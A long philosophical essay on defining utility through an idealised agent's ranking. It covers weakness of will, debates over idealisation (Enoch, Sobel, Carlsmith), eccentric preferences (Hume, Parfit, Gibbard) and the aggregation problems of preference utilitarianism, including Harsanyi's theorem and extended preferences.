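Sometimes the akratic act seems a better guide to what a person values than her judgement does. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn travels down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck believes he ought to turn Jim in, but can't bring himself to do it when he has the chance. Jonathan Bennett made the case famous among philosophers in 1974. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Huck bases his judgement mainly on the property rights of Jim's owner, Miss Watson, and leaves out his affection for Jim. Nomy Arpaly thinks Huck is responding to Jim's humanity, although he doesn't realise that this is a good reason to help him.

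If Huck had a stronger will and the same judgement, he would hand Jim over. On the judgement version of the proposal, a world where Jim goes back to slavery therefore has more utility for Huck than one where Jim stays free. This seems wrong even as a claim about Huck's own standards. Appealing to Huck's second-order desires makes the problem worse, because he thinks badly of himself for his weakness and might well wish he could overcome it.

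A defender can reply that Huck's judgement is about his duty, and that he might still prefer the world in which Jim is free. Hare would add that Huck may only be repeating what the people around him call right. These replies are reasonable for Huck, but they don't work for Arpaly's own example, Emily, whose judgement is about how to live her own life. Emily has always thought it best for her to get a PhD in chemistry. She is increasingly restless and sad, and her talents don't suit the subject, but whenever she reconsiders, she discounts these feelings and decides to carry on. One day she quits on impulse, against her judgement. Arpaly argues that quitting fits better with Emily's beliefs and desires as a whole, and that "an agent's best judgment is just another belief".

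Traditionalists answer that Emily is still irrational, since she ignores her own conclusion about what she has most reason to do. They may be right, but this is a criticism of how she decided. It doesn't show that her conclusion is a better guide to what she values than her restlessness is.

Hinchman (2012), in *Rational requirements and 'rational' akrasia*, agrees with the traditionalists that akrasia is never rational, but argues that there are two rational ways to escape it. He considers the rational requirement that, if you judge that you ought to do something, you intend to do it. Emily can satisfy it either by forming the intention to stay or by giving up the judgement that she ought to. Forgetting the judgement or abandoning it out of perversity wouldn't count as reasoning. But she may take her failure to commit to chemistry as a sign that she shouldn't trust her judgement about it,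 and if her mistrust is reasonable, she can reason her way to dropping the judgement.

Emily could be free of weakness of will in two ways. She could stay in the laboratory because she thinks she should, or she could decide that chemistry isn't for her and leave. Either way she would act on her own judgement, but the two judgements rank the careers in opposite orders. The term "strong-willed" suggests the Emily who stays, while Arpaly's argument favours the one who leaves. To choose between them, a defender of the definition could ask which judgement fits better with everything else Emily cares about. Her utility would then depend on all her concerns, including the ones she discounts, and her present judgement would be only one piece of evidence about it.

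## Why should the ideal ranking have authority?

Even if a defender of the proposal can answer all these doubts, and the smoker has exactly one ideal ranking, with quitting above smoking, she can still ask why she should care about it. It is the ranking that a woman more consistent and resolute than she is would give.

David Enoch raised a general version of this question in "Why Idealize?" (2005). Many philosophers think that our attitudes make things good for us, but that only the attitudes we would have under better conditions count. Enoch asks what justifies this restriction. If you want to know the time, you have reason to charge your watch's battery, because a working watch is more likely to match the real time. But if it were three o'clock because your watch showed three, no reading could be wrong and you would have no reason to charge the battery. Realists, who think some things are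 valuable whatever anyone thinks of them, can say that calm and knowledge help us to notice value, but people who think that attitudes create value can't give this answer.

They could reply that actual attitudes give absurd results. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006), a blog post, considers the view that an act is wrong for you if and only if you disapprove of it. On that view you are already as morally discerning as you could be, so reflecting is pointless. Enoch accepts that idealised attitudes give more plausible answers. But he thinks a theory needs a further reason for idealising, since philosophers could devise many theories that get the answers right.

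David Lewis had offered such a reason. When we aren't sure whether something is good for us, we try to imagine it more fully, so his theory follows what people already do. Enoch answers that people do this because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that there is an independent fact about value to discover. He makes an exception for philosophers who admit they are revising the ordinary idea of value and keeping only the parts they can defend. This exception is large, because Lewis, Brandt and Railton all presented their theories in roughly this way.

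### Wanting the thing itself

The best-known reply, in Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), describes a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers clean her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time and vary the order. They do this only so that she responds to the ice cream and not to traces of toothpaste. They needn't know her favourite in advance, or think that she has one independently of her own tastes.

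Sobel thinks that information does the same for desires. A woman may be desperate to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and would be miserable. In one sense she wants to marry him, but she is attracted to a marriage she has imagined. Sobel says that desires that survive an accurate understanding are "more genuinely for their object". This is a reason to favour them that doesn't depend on an independent standard of value.

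Enoch also claims that anyone who bases value on attitudes should start with actual ones. Part of the appeal of such theories is that a person's good can't be alien to her, and he thinks only her actual attitudes guarantee this. Sobel answers that people seldom feel alienated from what they would want if they knew more. A visitor who asks locals where to eat doesn't worry that their advice will give her somebody else's desires. A person may, however, disown some of her actual desires. Enoch wasn't persuaded and responded in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

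Sobel seems right about information, but his argument supports full knowledge, which the proposal leaves out. It does not support the proposal's two conditions, consistency and strength of will. The smoker could fully understand quitting, smoking and cutting down and still have circular preferences among them. She could also know exactly what she is doing each time she lights a cigarette against her own judgement. A defender can use Sobel's argument to explain why the smoker must be told what each world-state contains, but needs a different argument for the two conditions.

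Dale Dorsey argues that both sides have overlooked how different the roles of idealisation can be. He thinks subjectivism does require idealised attitudes, though not in the way most subjectivists suppose. We can distinguish giving the smoker new attitudes from working out what her existing ones amount to. She gains a new attitude if she learns what emphysema is like and starts to dread it. When she notices that her preferences form a circle and drops the one she takes least seriously, she is closer to interpreting attitudes she already had. A defender of the proposal wants only to interpret existing attitudes, which should need less justification than adding new ones.

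### Standards people already accept

The smoker criticises herself for lighting up after deciding not to, and she would probably be embarrassed to discover that her preferences were circular. But she has never blamed herself for failing to live every possible life. This suggests a way to justify requiring consistency and strength of will but not full information, since she already holds herself to the first two.

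On Connie Rosati's theory, as Sobel describes it, a person's good depends on what she would want under conditions that she accepts as authoritative, at least when she is sober and aware. The ideal then gets its authority from the actual person. If the smoker trusts her judgement most when she has no craving, she herself gives us a reason to consult what she would want without one.

This works best for strength of will. Enoch would ask why the smoker's judgement should count and her craving shouldn't. He puts a similar question to Donald Hubin, who counts only what people want for its own sake, and to Robert Noggle, who favours desires people identify with. The smoker can answer that she has considered the craving and decided against it. That is a good answer for her, but not for someone like Emily the chemist, who has good reason to distrust her own verdict.

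Consistency is harder to justify in this way. When experimenters showed people that their choices broke an axiom, many of them gave up the axiom or left the conflict unresolved. The argument from accepted standards gives those people no reason to heed a consistent ranking. Even someone who values consistency may value other things more. The smoker might like to have orderly preferences, but not if it means giving up her hope of managing on one cigarette a day. She holds both attitudes, and it isn't obvious that the more abstract one should take priority.

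A theory of utility needs consistent agents because someone with circular preferences has no utility function. But this doesn't give anyone a reason to defer to the ideal ranking. Similarly, a librarian who has to put each book on one shelf needs to assign it a single subject, but that doesn't give authors a reason to stick to one.

Full consistency may also be more than anyone could demand of herself. Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, notes that the theorems behind cardinal utility assume complete preferences over infinitely many prospects. Each preference takes up mental resources, so a human being can't have infinitely many, and rationality can hardly require the impossible. Some decision theorists therefore require only that a person's preferences could be extended to a complete and coherent set. The smoker could hold herself to that. But many extensions are usually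 possible, and her wish to be coherent gives her no reason to treat any one of them as her own.

For some people, the argument from accepted standards also supports a condition beyond consistency and strength of will. Many people say they wish they had known what a job or a marriage would be like before they chose it. They accept being informed as a standard as much as they accept strength of will. If authority comes from what each agent accepts, the right idealisation may differ from person to person.

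### Consistent eccentrics

A perfectly consistent and strong-willed person could still want appalling things, such as, in David Hume's example, the destruction of the world rather than a scratch on his finger. Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* that reason concerns truth and falsehood, and that passions are neither true nor false. He concluded that a preference can be unreasonable only if it rests on a false belief, such as that something exists when it doesn't or that a useless method will work. He added that it would be just as compatible with reason to choose his own total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest uneasiness.

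Consistency does not limit what a person may care about, or how much. A consistent person could rank avoiding a scratched finger above everyone's survival. We can accept that ranking as a description of his priorities, but it is much harder to believe that he has good reason to act on them.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes a man whose preferences harm only himself. He cares about all his future pains and pleasures except those that will fall on a Tuesday. On Tuesdays, he minds pain as much as anyone. But beforehand he would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on a Wednesday, even though he doesn't believe that pain hurts less on Tuesdays or that somebody else will feel it. Parfit thinks this man is plainly irrational. If Parfit is right, rationality must require more than consistent preferences and true beliefs.

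The case is also a problem for the idea that weak-willed people should side with their earlier plans. On Monday, the man books an agonising operation for the next day. He supports this plan until Tuesday, when he has to suffer and is desperate to cancel. A stronger will would make him go through with the operation, even though the plan was eccentric and he is sensible to want to abandon it.

Allan Gibbard's example is closer to real life than indifference to Tuesdays. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), he imagines an ideally coherent anorexic who would rather starve to death than lose her thin figure. She knows what starvation will do to her, and none of her other preferences conflict with this one. Gibbard thinks that calling an act rational expresses acceptance of norms that permit it, so he can call her starvation irrational without finding a mistake in her facts or her logic. His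 example shows that people can disagree with a preference even when they can find no error behind it. It also shows that a familiar and dangerous motive can pass the proposal's test.

Sharon Street accepts such results in a 2009 paper. She thinks that what matters to a creature depends on its own values, and that a coherent creature with very different values would have different reasons. She argues that Parfit's man seems less irrational when we imagine him in detail, and *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post replying to her, explains how.

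If the man's attitude changes at midnight, his earlier and later selves are in conflict, almost as if a different person took over his body every Tuesday. Street therefore imagines a man called Indy whose attitude never changes. Through some odd process of evolution, Indy feels detached from pain every Tuesday, like a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals. He still has the sensation, but it doesn't distress him. It then seems quite reasonable for him to schedule his operations for Tuesdays.

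The post objects that Indy may care about suffering in the ordinary way but suffer less on Tuesdays. If someone locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday because his pain had stopped bothering him. To test him properly, we should offer him a choice between intense suffering on a Tuesday, produced by a machine that also makes him think it is Wednesday, and moderate suffering on an actual Wednesday. If he chooses Wednesday, he isn't indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit's original man.

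This is a good objection to using Indy to make the view attractive. But Street can still say that a man who chose Tuesday would be doing what he had most reason to do, however strange it seems to us. Our sense that he is irrational shows that we call people irrational for more than inconsistency. It doesn't show that his own standards support a different ranking, so it counts against the authority of his ranking but not against the definition of utility.

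Accepting the eccentrics is also less troubling than it sounds. We can agree that Hume's man has no reason of his own to save the world and still stop him, because we have plenty of reasons to. Real people with disturbing preferences also usually have others that conflict with them. Most people with anorexia want to live, to see their friends and to stop thinking about food, so making their preferences consistent might well remove the wish to starve. But Gibbard stipulates that his anorexic has no such conflicting preferences. We want to stop her out of concern for her, and Street's view doesn't easily explain that concern if she has most reason to starve.

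### Goodness instead of preference

Wedgwood's alternative avoids giving eccentric preferences this kind of authority. He asks why our preferences should dictate what we do when we can resist them. But his main argument is that the theory of maximising utility fails even on its own terms, because no ordinary kind of preference is suitable for it.

If preferring something means liking it more, even a perfectly rational person's preferences may not form a consistent ranking, because she can have mixed feelings. For example, she may like a friend's company because he is witty and dislike it because he is callous.

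Preferring one option to another might instead mean choosing it, or more exactly, counting it as eligible and the alternative as ineligible. Suppose someone can't rank a career in the army against one in the church. If those are her only options, both are eligible. If we add an army career that pays $500 more, the original army career is no longer eligible, but the church still is. She now "prefers" the church to the original army career, although she didn't before. No utility function can represent this, because each career would need a fixed utility whatever else was on offer.

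That leaves the judgement that one option is better than another, which is also the best reading of the proposal. This reading has difficulty with uncertainty. Suppose a woman is 55% sure that A is better than B, but only by 1 unit, and 45% sure that B is better by 100. She thinks A is probably better, but she should obviously choose B, whose expected advantage is 0.45 × 100 − 0.55 × 1 = 44.45 units. She is guided by how good she expects each option to be. We could call this expectation her preference, and it would then satisfy the standard axioms of coherence. But Wedgwood thinks that preference and utility would be redundant, because her beliefs about goodness would already be enough to guide her choice.

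He concludes that rational choice maximises the expectation of a special kind of goodness, which he calls "choiceworthiness". It has to be a special kind because a cautious person may reasonably take 100 units of an ordinary good for certain over an even chance of 201 units or nothing, although the gamble has the higher expectation (100.5). Choiceworthiness also has to depend on which options are available, and it sometimes leaves two of them unranked, as with the army and the church.

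The theory has a natural answer to Enoch. If some options really are more choiceworthy than others, a clear head and good information help us detect which ones are, just as a charged battery helps a measuring instrument give accurate readings. The theory also lets us say that Parfit's man is wrong about what is worth choosing. But Wedgwood infers what choiceworthiness is like mainly from the role it has to play in his theory. He still needs an account of what makes an option choiceworthy, and someone who shares Hume's doubts will suspect that there isn't one.

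His point about redundancy is harder to avoid. When the smoker judges that quitting is better, she is thinking about her lungs and her daughter, not her own ranking. Telling her that quitting has more utility for her would add nothing to her reasons. A defender can accept this and say that the ranking is for other people. An economist who wants to know what the smoker is aiming at needs a record of her judgements, even if the smoker doesn't. Utility would then be a useful description of an agent but have no authority over her.

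### Which self to listen to

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion in an essay on the limits of idealised values. The view that a person's values are those of her idealised self had been roughly his best guess about ethics, but he came to doubt that it could give anyone a privileged standard.

Carlsmith contrasts people with an imaginary robot whose programmers have written "maximise paperclips" in a particular place in its code. We could idealise the robot by making it cleverer and better informed while keeping its goal fixed, but we wouldn't need to do this to discover the goal, because we could read the code. Human values aren't written in one place, and they are mixed up with beliefs and habits. An idealisation therefore has to turn the mixture into something definite, and we have no original to compare the result with.

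Carlsmith then imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines, for reasons he can't understand, and tells him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. It may have seen something precious that he can't, or it may have become a stranger with bizarre tastes. He doubts that there is any fact about which of these has happened.

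The agent's own attitudes can't always settle which idealisation counts, because her attitudes to idealisation can conflict, just as her other attitudes do. Treating those attitudes as final also rules out the possibility that she has chosen a bad procedure. Asking which procedure her idealised self would choose is circular, because we need a procedure to determine what her idealised self would choose. Nor is it enough that the idealised agent would approve of the procedure that produced her, since a man brainwashed into loving paperclips would probably approve of the brainwashing.

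The smoker's circular preferences show how easily an idealized agent can approve of herself, even under the proposal's modest conditions. She could break the circle by putting quitting first and be glad that she stopped fooling herself, or by putting smoking first and be glad that she stopped nagging herself. She would be consistent either way, so the actual smoker can't use that approval to decide which ranking to adopt.

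Carlsmith considers the hope that different idealisations would mostly agree. They might at least agree that nobody should spend her life eating bricks, and that much agreement may be enough for many practical purposes. Where they disagree, he thinks the actual person has to choose which to heed, and that this choice partly creates her values. A friend of his was upset by the thought that his ideal self might resemble Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith answers that the friend could refuse to follow that ideal self. On this view, ideal selves are advisers whom the agent can trust to different degrees.

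Some readers accepted most of this but defended idealisation as a rule of thumb. One suggested moving in small steps, with each slightly improved self approving the next, much as people often put off a hard decision until they have slept. The reader admitted that this doesn't work as a definition and becomes less useful once the most obvious faults are gone. This gives some support for stopping at two conditions, consistency and a strong will. A smoker is only a small step from a version of herself with a stronger will, so she has more reason to trust that version than a vastly more intelligent being.

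Another reader discussed an argument that deferring to an idealisation is always safe. If all the good procedures converge, a person gains by following them, and if they don't, no outcome is better than another, so she loses nothing. The reader objected that this holds only for people who don't yet know what they value. Someone with firm convictions may lose something she thinks is worth fighting for. The smoker who is sure she wants to quit therefore has less to gain from consulting her ideal self than one who has no idea what she wants.

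A different reply questions how free the choice between advisers could be. Nobody chooses from a neutral position outside her own mind, so the smoker's existing habits and fears would influence whom she trusts, and on another day she might decide differently. Carlsmith answered that taking responsibility for the decision changes the situation, though he didn't claim to have removed this dependence. Someone who takes responsibility no longer has to assume that one of the advisers was right all along. But the proposal requires that assumption, because it treats the smoker's utilities as already fixed by the ranking her ideal self would give.

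## Is this the utility that utilitarians add up?

Even if the smoker declines to follow her ideal ranking, other people may have a use for it. A utilitarian official needs a number for each person, and the smoker's might come from her ideal ranking. But "utility" would then have to describe what she ranks highest and also measure what is good for her.

Bentham used utility only as a measure of people's good. *Under which descriptions?* (1982), a chapter in the collection that Sen and Williams edited, points out that modern utilitarians more often base utility on preferences, which can be of any sort. Someone may want more pleasure for others rather than for herself, or want something that gives nobody pleasure.

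### Wanting a stranger to recover

A ranking of world-states covers everything the agent cares about. The smoker may rank a world in which whales survive above one in which they die out a century after her death, even if her own life is the same in both. Under the proposal, the world in which whales survive then has more utility for her.

Parfit shows why this is awkward in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*. He imagines meeting a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease. He feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and Parfit never learns that the stranger recovered. If a person's life goes better whenever he gets what he wants, the recovery makes Parfit's life go better. Parfit finds this implausible, and most people agree.

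Parfit preferred the world in which the stranger lived, so an accurate ranking of his preferences should put that world higher. The mistake is to read that ranking as a measure of how well Parfit's own life went.

The usual remedy is to count only preferences about oneself. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, treat this as a standard refinement, though they admit the line is hard to draw. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, thinks this restriction leaves out too much. If a fan's deepest desire is for his team to win, a win is surely good for him, even though the desire isn't about him or his life.

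The remedy also changes the proposal. We would now have to ask how the smoker would rank world-states if she were consistent, strong-willed and concerned only with herself. She may not know how to answer, because she wants her daughter to be healthy for her daughter's sake, but her own life would also go badly if her daughter fell ill.

### Giving up the last slice

Overvold (1980), in *Self-Interest and the Concept of Self-Sacrifice*, gave a logical argument for distinguishing preference from interest. Self-sacrifice has to be voluntary, informed and against the agent's own interest. If her interest is whatever she most wants to do, all things considered, then every voluntary and informed act serves her interest, and self-sacrifice is impossible.

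The argument is especially damaging if we read the proposal as a theory of well-being. On that reading, a strong-willed person who knows the facts always gets the best result she can for herself, because she does what she judges best. Only weak-willed or badly informed people could act against their own interests. We could call a firefighter's entry into a burning building a sacrifice only if she were weak-willed or badly informed.

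Heathwood defends a desire theory of well-being, but his defense does not support using the ranking to measure well-being. In one of his cases, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers, and you can save them only by diverting it onto yourself. You pull the lever because you most prefer the outcome in which they live. A desire theorist can still call this a sacrifice by adding up the satisfied desires in your whole life, since you would have satisfied many more if you had lived.

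This reply doesn't work when the sacrifice is small. You and a friend both badly want the last slice of pizza. You say you couldn't eat another thing, and your friend takes it. You crave the slice all evening but never wish you had chosen differently. You did what you most wanted and lost no later satisfactions, yet you plainly gave something up.

Heathwood explains this with the distinction between genuine and behavioural desires that Fanciullo also uses. You were genuinely attracted to the pizza, but your desire for your friend to have it was merely behavioural. Heathwood thinks only genuine desires count towards well-being.

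Heathwood also describes a smoker who resolves to quit and spends a month resisting almost constant cravings. At every moment he gets what he most wants, which is not to smoke. At the end of the month, he dies of a brain aneurysm unrelated to smoking. Heathwood concludes that the man would have been better off smoking, because he had the hard month and none of the later benefit. If the man had known about the aneurysm, he might have agreed. But he might still have wanted to die a non-smoker, and then his ranking would put quitting first even though it gave him a worse month.

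There may be a good theory of well-being that uses only people's desires. But it would add up satisfied attractions, and a person's considered ranking of whole worlds can differ from the ranking those sums give.

### Friends and enemies

Some utilitarians may add up the rankings anyway, because they think morality should give people what they want. Ronald Dworkin argued in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) that this would be unfair. He distinguished "personal" preferences, about what people have or enjoy themselves, from "external" preferences, about what other people get.

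In one of Dworkin's examples, a town has to choose between a swimming pool and a theatre. Suppose 40 residents want to use the theatre, 30 want to use the pool, and 30 would use neither but admire swimmers and so want the town to build the pool. The pool wins by 60 to 40 if all preferences count, but the theatre wins by 40 to 30 if only personal preferences count. Dworkin called the first result a form of double counting, because the swimmers benefit from other people's preferences as well as their own.

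The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that nobody is counted twice. Each admirer has one preference, and leaving it out would mean she isn't counted at all. Hart seems right if the total is meant to measure how well an outcome fits what people want, but Dworkin has the better case if it is meant to measure how much good they receive, since the admirers won't swim. Ng makes a similar complaint about the mother who wants her son to do well.

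The practical danger is that popular people would count for more. If a child with 20 devoted relatives were ill, 21 people's preferences would favor her recovery, while a sick orphan might have only his own. Tomasik (2006) notes in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* that if everyone cared about everyone, most of what was good for each person would happen to other people. He suggests that this may seem weird only because people direct so much of their concern toward themselves. That self-concern makes the problem smaller, but the orphan's recovery would still count for less.

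Tomasik has reasons for counting some preferences about the outside world. If a friend left you alone with her diary, marked private, and you read it without anyone finding out, he thinks you would still violate her preference. Most people would agree that you shouldn't read it, but they could say that reading it would wrong her without making her life worse.

Harsanyi left hostile preferences out of the sum because he thought utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards other people, and goodwill to one person can't require us to help him hurt another. In his view, a malicious person is still a member of the moral community, so his other preferences still count. In later work, Harsanyi followed Dworkin and also left out kindly preferences about other people, so that those with many well-wishers wouldn't get extra weight.

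A consistent, strong-willed agent can still be malicious, so a utilitarian who excludes malicious preferences is no longer adding up the utilities the proposal defines. The utilitarian also needs other utilities to replace them. Suppose an envious man would rather that he and his neighbour both had 5 than that he had 6 and his neighbour had 10. The utilitarian has to work out how he would rank these outcomes without envy, which means imagining him as kinder as well as more consistent.

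Joe Carlsmith gives an example in which sadists' preferences outweigh their victims', contrary to what many utilitarians hope. Huge numbers of sadists across the universe want there to be suffering in one patch of desert that they will never see. With enough sadists, the total favours the suffering. Carlsmith compares this with a case in which a crowd of agents want the same patch turned into paperclips and one conservationist wants it left as sand. The two cases can look identical if we record only who prefers what, and how strongly. To treat them differently, we need to think that preventing suffering matters in a way that preserving sand doesn't.

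### The size of Ben's numbers

Suppose we have solved all this, and each person's ranking covers only what matters for her own life. We still can't add the rankings up. Let Ann prefer world-state X and Ben prefer world-state Y:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's utility | 1 | 0 |
| Ben's utility | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 1 |
| Total if we double Ben's numbers | 1 | 2 |

Doubling Ben's numbers doesn't change how he ranks X and Y or which gambles he would accept. But it breaks the tie between their totals in favor of Y, and halving his numbers instead would break it in favor of X. The sum depends on the unit we choose for each person's utility function, and that choice is arbitrary.

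Greaves and Lederman insist that some comparisons between people are obviously true. For example, when Donald gives $5 to a charity that distributes mosquito nets, he loses much less than a child can expect to gain from protection against malaria. A hedonist could in principle base this comparison on the two people's brain states, but someone who starts from preferences has a separate ranking for each person and no obvious link between the rankings.

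### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 Harsanyi proved a theorem that seems to show that utilitarians are right to add. Bentham had told his readers to "sum up the numbers", but as Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, points out, he gave no argument for summing them. Harsanyi's argument concerns lotteries over outcomes, for a fixed group of people, and assumes three things:

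1. The ranking of lotteries as better or worse for each person satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms.
2. The ranking of lotteries as better or worse overall satisfies them too.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

It follows that a weighted sum of people's utilities represents the overall ranking:

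W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ, with every weight positive.

Ann and Ben show how this works. Add a world-state in which each has a utility of 1 (call it "both") and another in which each has 0 ("neither"). A coin toss between X and Y gives each of them an expected utility of ½. So does a coin toss between "both" and "neither". The two tosses are equally good for Ann and equally good for Ben, so by the third assumption they are equally good overall. By the second assumption, we can compare them by their expected values:

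½W(X) + ½W(Y) = ½W(both) + ½W(neither).

If we set W(neither) to 0, then W(both) = W(X) + W(Y). Helping both people is worth as much as helping Ann alone plus helping Ben alone, with nothing added for equality.

Someone who values equality can object that one toss is certain to leave one person with everything and the other with nothing, while the other toss treats them alike however it lands. Greaves acknowledges that this is a principled reason to reject the third assumption.

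Even if we accept all three assumptions, the theorem doesn't settle what to do about Ben. It shows that W(X) and W(Y) are both positive, but not which is greater. We can work out the weights from an overall ranking if someone already has one, but not from Ann's and Ben's own rankings. Greaves agrees that Harsanyi established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a different objection, which applies even to one person at a time. Harsanyi's numbers come from rankings of gambles, and nothing in the theorem shows that they measure well-being. Suppose well-being has its own scale, and Ann and Ben are both cautious, so that each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. In one world, Ann has a well-being of 9 and Ben has 0. In another, they each have 4. Total well-being is 9 in the first world and 8 in the second, so a traditional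 utilitarian prefers the first. Total utility is 3 in the first world and 4 in the second, so Harsanyi's formula with equal weights ranks the second higher.

Harsanyi never quite answered this. He said Sen would add up the same numbers as a utilitarian but refuse to call them welfare, which Harsanyi described as a "camouflage operation". In a short dialogue by Sen, one character asks what these welfare numbers could mean if they don't come from gambles. The character who speaks for Sen answers that the numbers reflect introspection.

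Greaves defends Harsanyi by questioning whether Sen's scale exists. Suppose someone asks whether a cubic package "twice as big" needs a doorway twice as wide. It does if "twice as big" means twice the length of each side. If it means twice the volume, the doorway needs to be only about 26% wider. We all know which of two cubes is bigger, but ordinary usage doesn't settle what "twice as big" means. Greaves thinks "well-being" was similarly unsettled before decision theory. People knew that some lives were better than others, and even that $100 does more good for a poor person than for a rich one, but their usage may not have fixed one exact scale. In that case, Harsanyi could choose a scale without changing what "well-being" means, and then show that utilitarianism is true on that scale.

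She also argues that gambles are a sensible way to measure utility, because how much risk it is worth taking to get something is evidently connected to how much that thing matters. The alternatives she considers aren't guaranteed to have this connection. One is to count the distinguishable steps of happiness between two states, but a change that seems small might contain a great many steps.

The defence works well against someone who can't say what else the numbers should measure, but less well against Bentham's modern followers, such as Kahneman and colleagues, who would say that they should measure pleasure. Greaves accepts that Sen and Weymark would be right if "well-being" definitely referred to a scale of this kind.

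Her defence also doesn't carry over to the ideal ranking. In her version of the theorem, each person's ranking is of what is better *for* that person. The proposal's rankings include strangers and whales, so using them in the theorem would bring back the problems of double counting and malice.

### Being somebody else

Harsanyi hoped to find the missing weights in what philosophers call "extended preferences", such as Ann's preference between being Ann in X and being Ben, with Ben's tastes, in Y. If Ann also ranks gambles over such possibilities, they can all be put on a single scale. Suppose she gives 10 to being Ann in X, 8 to being Ann in Y, 3 to being Ben in X and 9 to being Ben in Y. Moving from X to Y then lowers Ann's number by 2 and raises Ben's by 6, so Y is better.

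Greaves and Lederman think it can make sense for Ann to want to be Ben, even though she couldn't be. They borrow an example from the philosopher John Perry, who knows that somebody in the supermarket is spilling sugar, and then realises that he himself is doing it. He learns his own place in the world. They argue that if people can have beliefs about which person they are, they can have preferences about it too. The object of such a preference is a world together with a person in it.

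The more serious problem is that different people have different extended preferences. Harsanyi denied this. He thought that all differences in taste have causes, and that if we included the causes in the description of each life, everyone would rank the lives alike. Broome answered with the example of Olga, who values scholarship, and Neil, who values money. Olga would rather be an academic with an academic's tastes and upbringing than a banker with a banker's, while Neil would rather be the banker. They know all about the causes of their tastes, but they still rank the two lives differently.

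Combining such preferences can produce a circle. Suppose that Ann and Ben each prefer world G to world H for themselves, and that they have these extended preferences, from best to worst:

| | Best | | | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Ben in H | Ann in G | Ann in H | Ben in G |
| Ben | Ann in H | Ben in G | Ben in H | Ann in G |

If we respect each person's view of their own life, Ann and Ben are both better off in G than in H. Both would rather be Ann in H than Ben in G, and Ben in H than Ann in G. If we also respect these shared preferences, Ann in G is better off than Ann in H, who is better off than Ben in G, who is better off than Ben in H, who is better off than Ann in G. This combined ranking is circular, even though Ann's and Ben's own rankings are both consistent.

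The circle could not arise if everyone had to accept each person's ranking of that person's own life. But Greaves and Lederman see no reason why everyone must. Olga may think so little of bankers' tastes that she ranks having them and working as an academic, which would frustrate them, above having them and working as a banker.

We could idealise people further, so that they never prefer a worse life to a better one. This removes the circle, but whenever two idealised people disagree about which of two lives to prefer, neither life can be better than the other. In a large population, somebody will probably prefer a life with less education, and then a life with more of it can't be better than an otherwise similar life with less.

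Or we could require ideal preferences to match the facts about better lives exactly, which would make everyone agree. But then, strangely, what Robert would ideally prefer could depend on whether Sarah exists, simply because he has to agree with her. The requirement is also close to circular, since preferences would be rational because they matched what was better, and lives would be better because rational preferences favoured them.

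Making people ideally consistent and strong-willed is not enough to make Olga and Neil agree. Each of them could give a rate for trading Ann's utility against Ben's, but their rates may differ, and neither rate comes from Ann or Ben.

Greaves and Lederman end with two other ideas. One is to use the shape of each person's ranking, for instance by treating everyone's best outcome as equally good and everyone's worst as equally bad. Tomasik gives a good counterexample. One agent's only possible outcomes are eating 62 cookies and eating 63. Another will have either a fulfilling life or many days of torture followed by death. If we score both agents from 0 to 100, the extra cookie matters as much as avoiding the torture.

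The other idea is that there are basic facts comparing how strongly different people want things, as when we say that one child wants the ice cream more than another does. Tomasik also prefers to weight preferences by intensity. Such facts would determine the size of Ben's numbers, but that information would come from the strength of his desires, not from his ranking.

### Helping people on their own terms

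Tomasik sees most of these problems and still leans towards a utilitarianism of idealised preferences. His main argument is the Golden Rule. He would want others to do what he cares about most, which is not always what would make him happiest, so he thinks he should do the same for them. He admits that different ways of idealising a person may give very different results, which troubles him, but he would rather pick a plausible procedure than count people's preferences as they are.

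He also admits that it is hard to weigh different people's preferences against each other. Measuring preferences by what people would pay favours the rich, and measuring them by bargaining power gives animals and babies no weight in their own right. Counting everyone equally seems fairer, but leaves open what "equally" means. Imagining that you might turn out to be anyone doesn't settle this either, because you would still have to decide whether you are equally likely to be each creature or whether the chances depend on, say, brain size.

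Tomasik also overrides some preferences. A person might refuse to accept one second of torture for an eternity of bliss. Taken literally, this preference is infinitely strong and would outweigh everyone else's, so Tomasik would treat it as very strong but finite. That is sensible, but the strength assigned to the preference then depends partly on Tomasik's judgment.

Carlsmith thinks anyone who wants to help others faces a dilemma here. Suppose you can give Sally and Bob five units of pleasure each, or give Sally nine and Bob none. Sally wants pleasure for herself, and Bob mostly wants it for Sally too. If you add up pleasure, you choose five each, for a total of 10 rather than 9. But although you acted for their sake, only you prefer this result. Sally and Bob both wanted the other option, and would still want it after ideal reflection. Carlsmith says he would be similarly annoyed if you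 sent him on a luxury cruise when you could have raised by 5% the chance of a utopia he would never see.

The alternative is to give people whatever their idealised selves want overall. Carlsmith finds this appealing. If a man far away longs for someone to add a tennis ball to a box he will never open, Carlsmith would happily add it. But he wouldn't build paperclip factories instead of saving lives, however many distant agents wanted paperclips, and he wouldn't do anything for the sadists.

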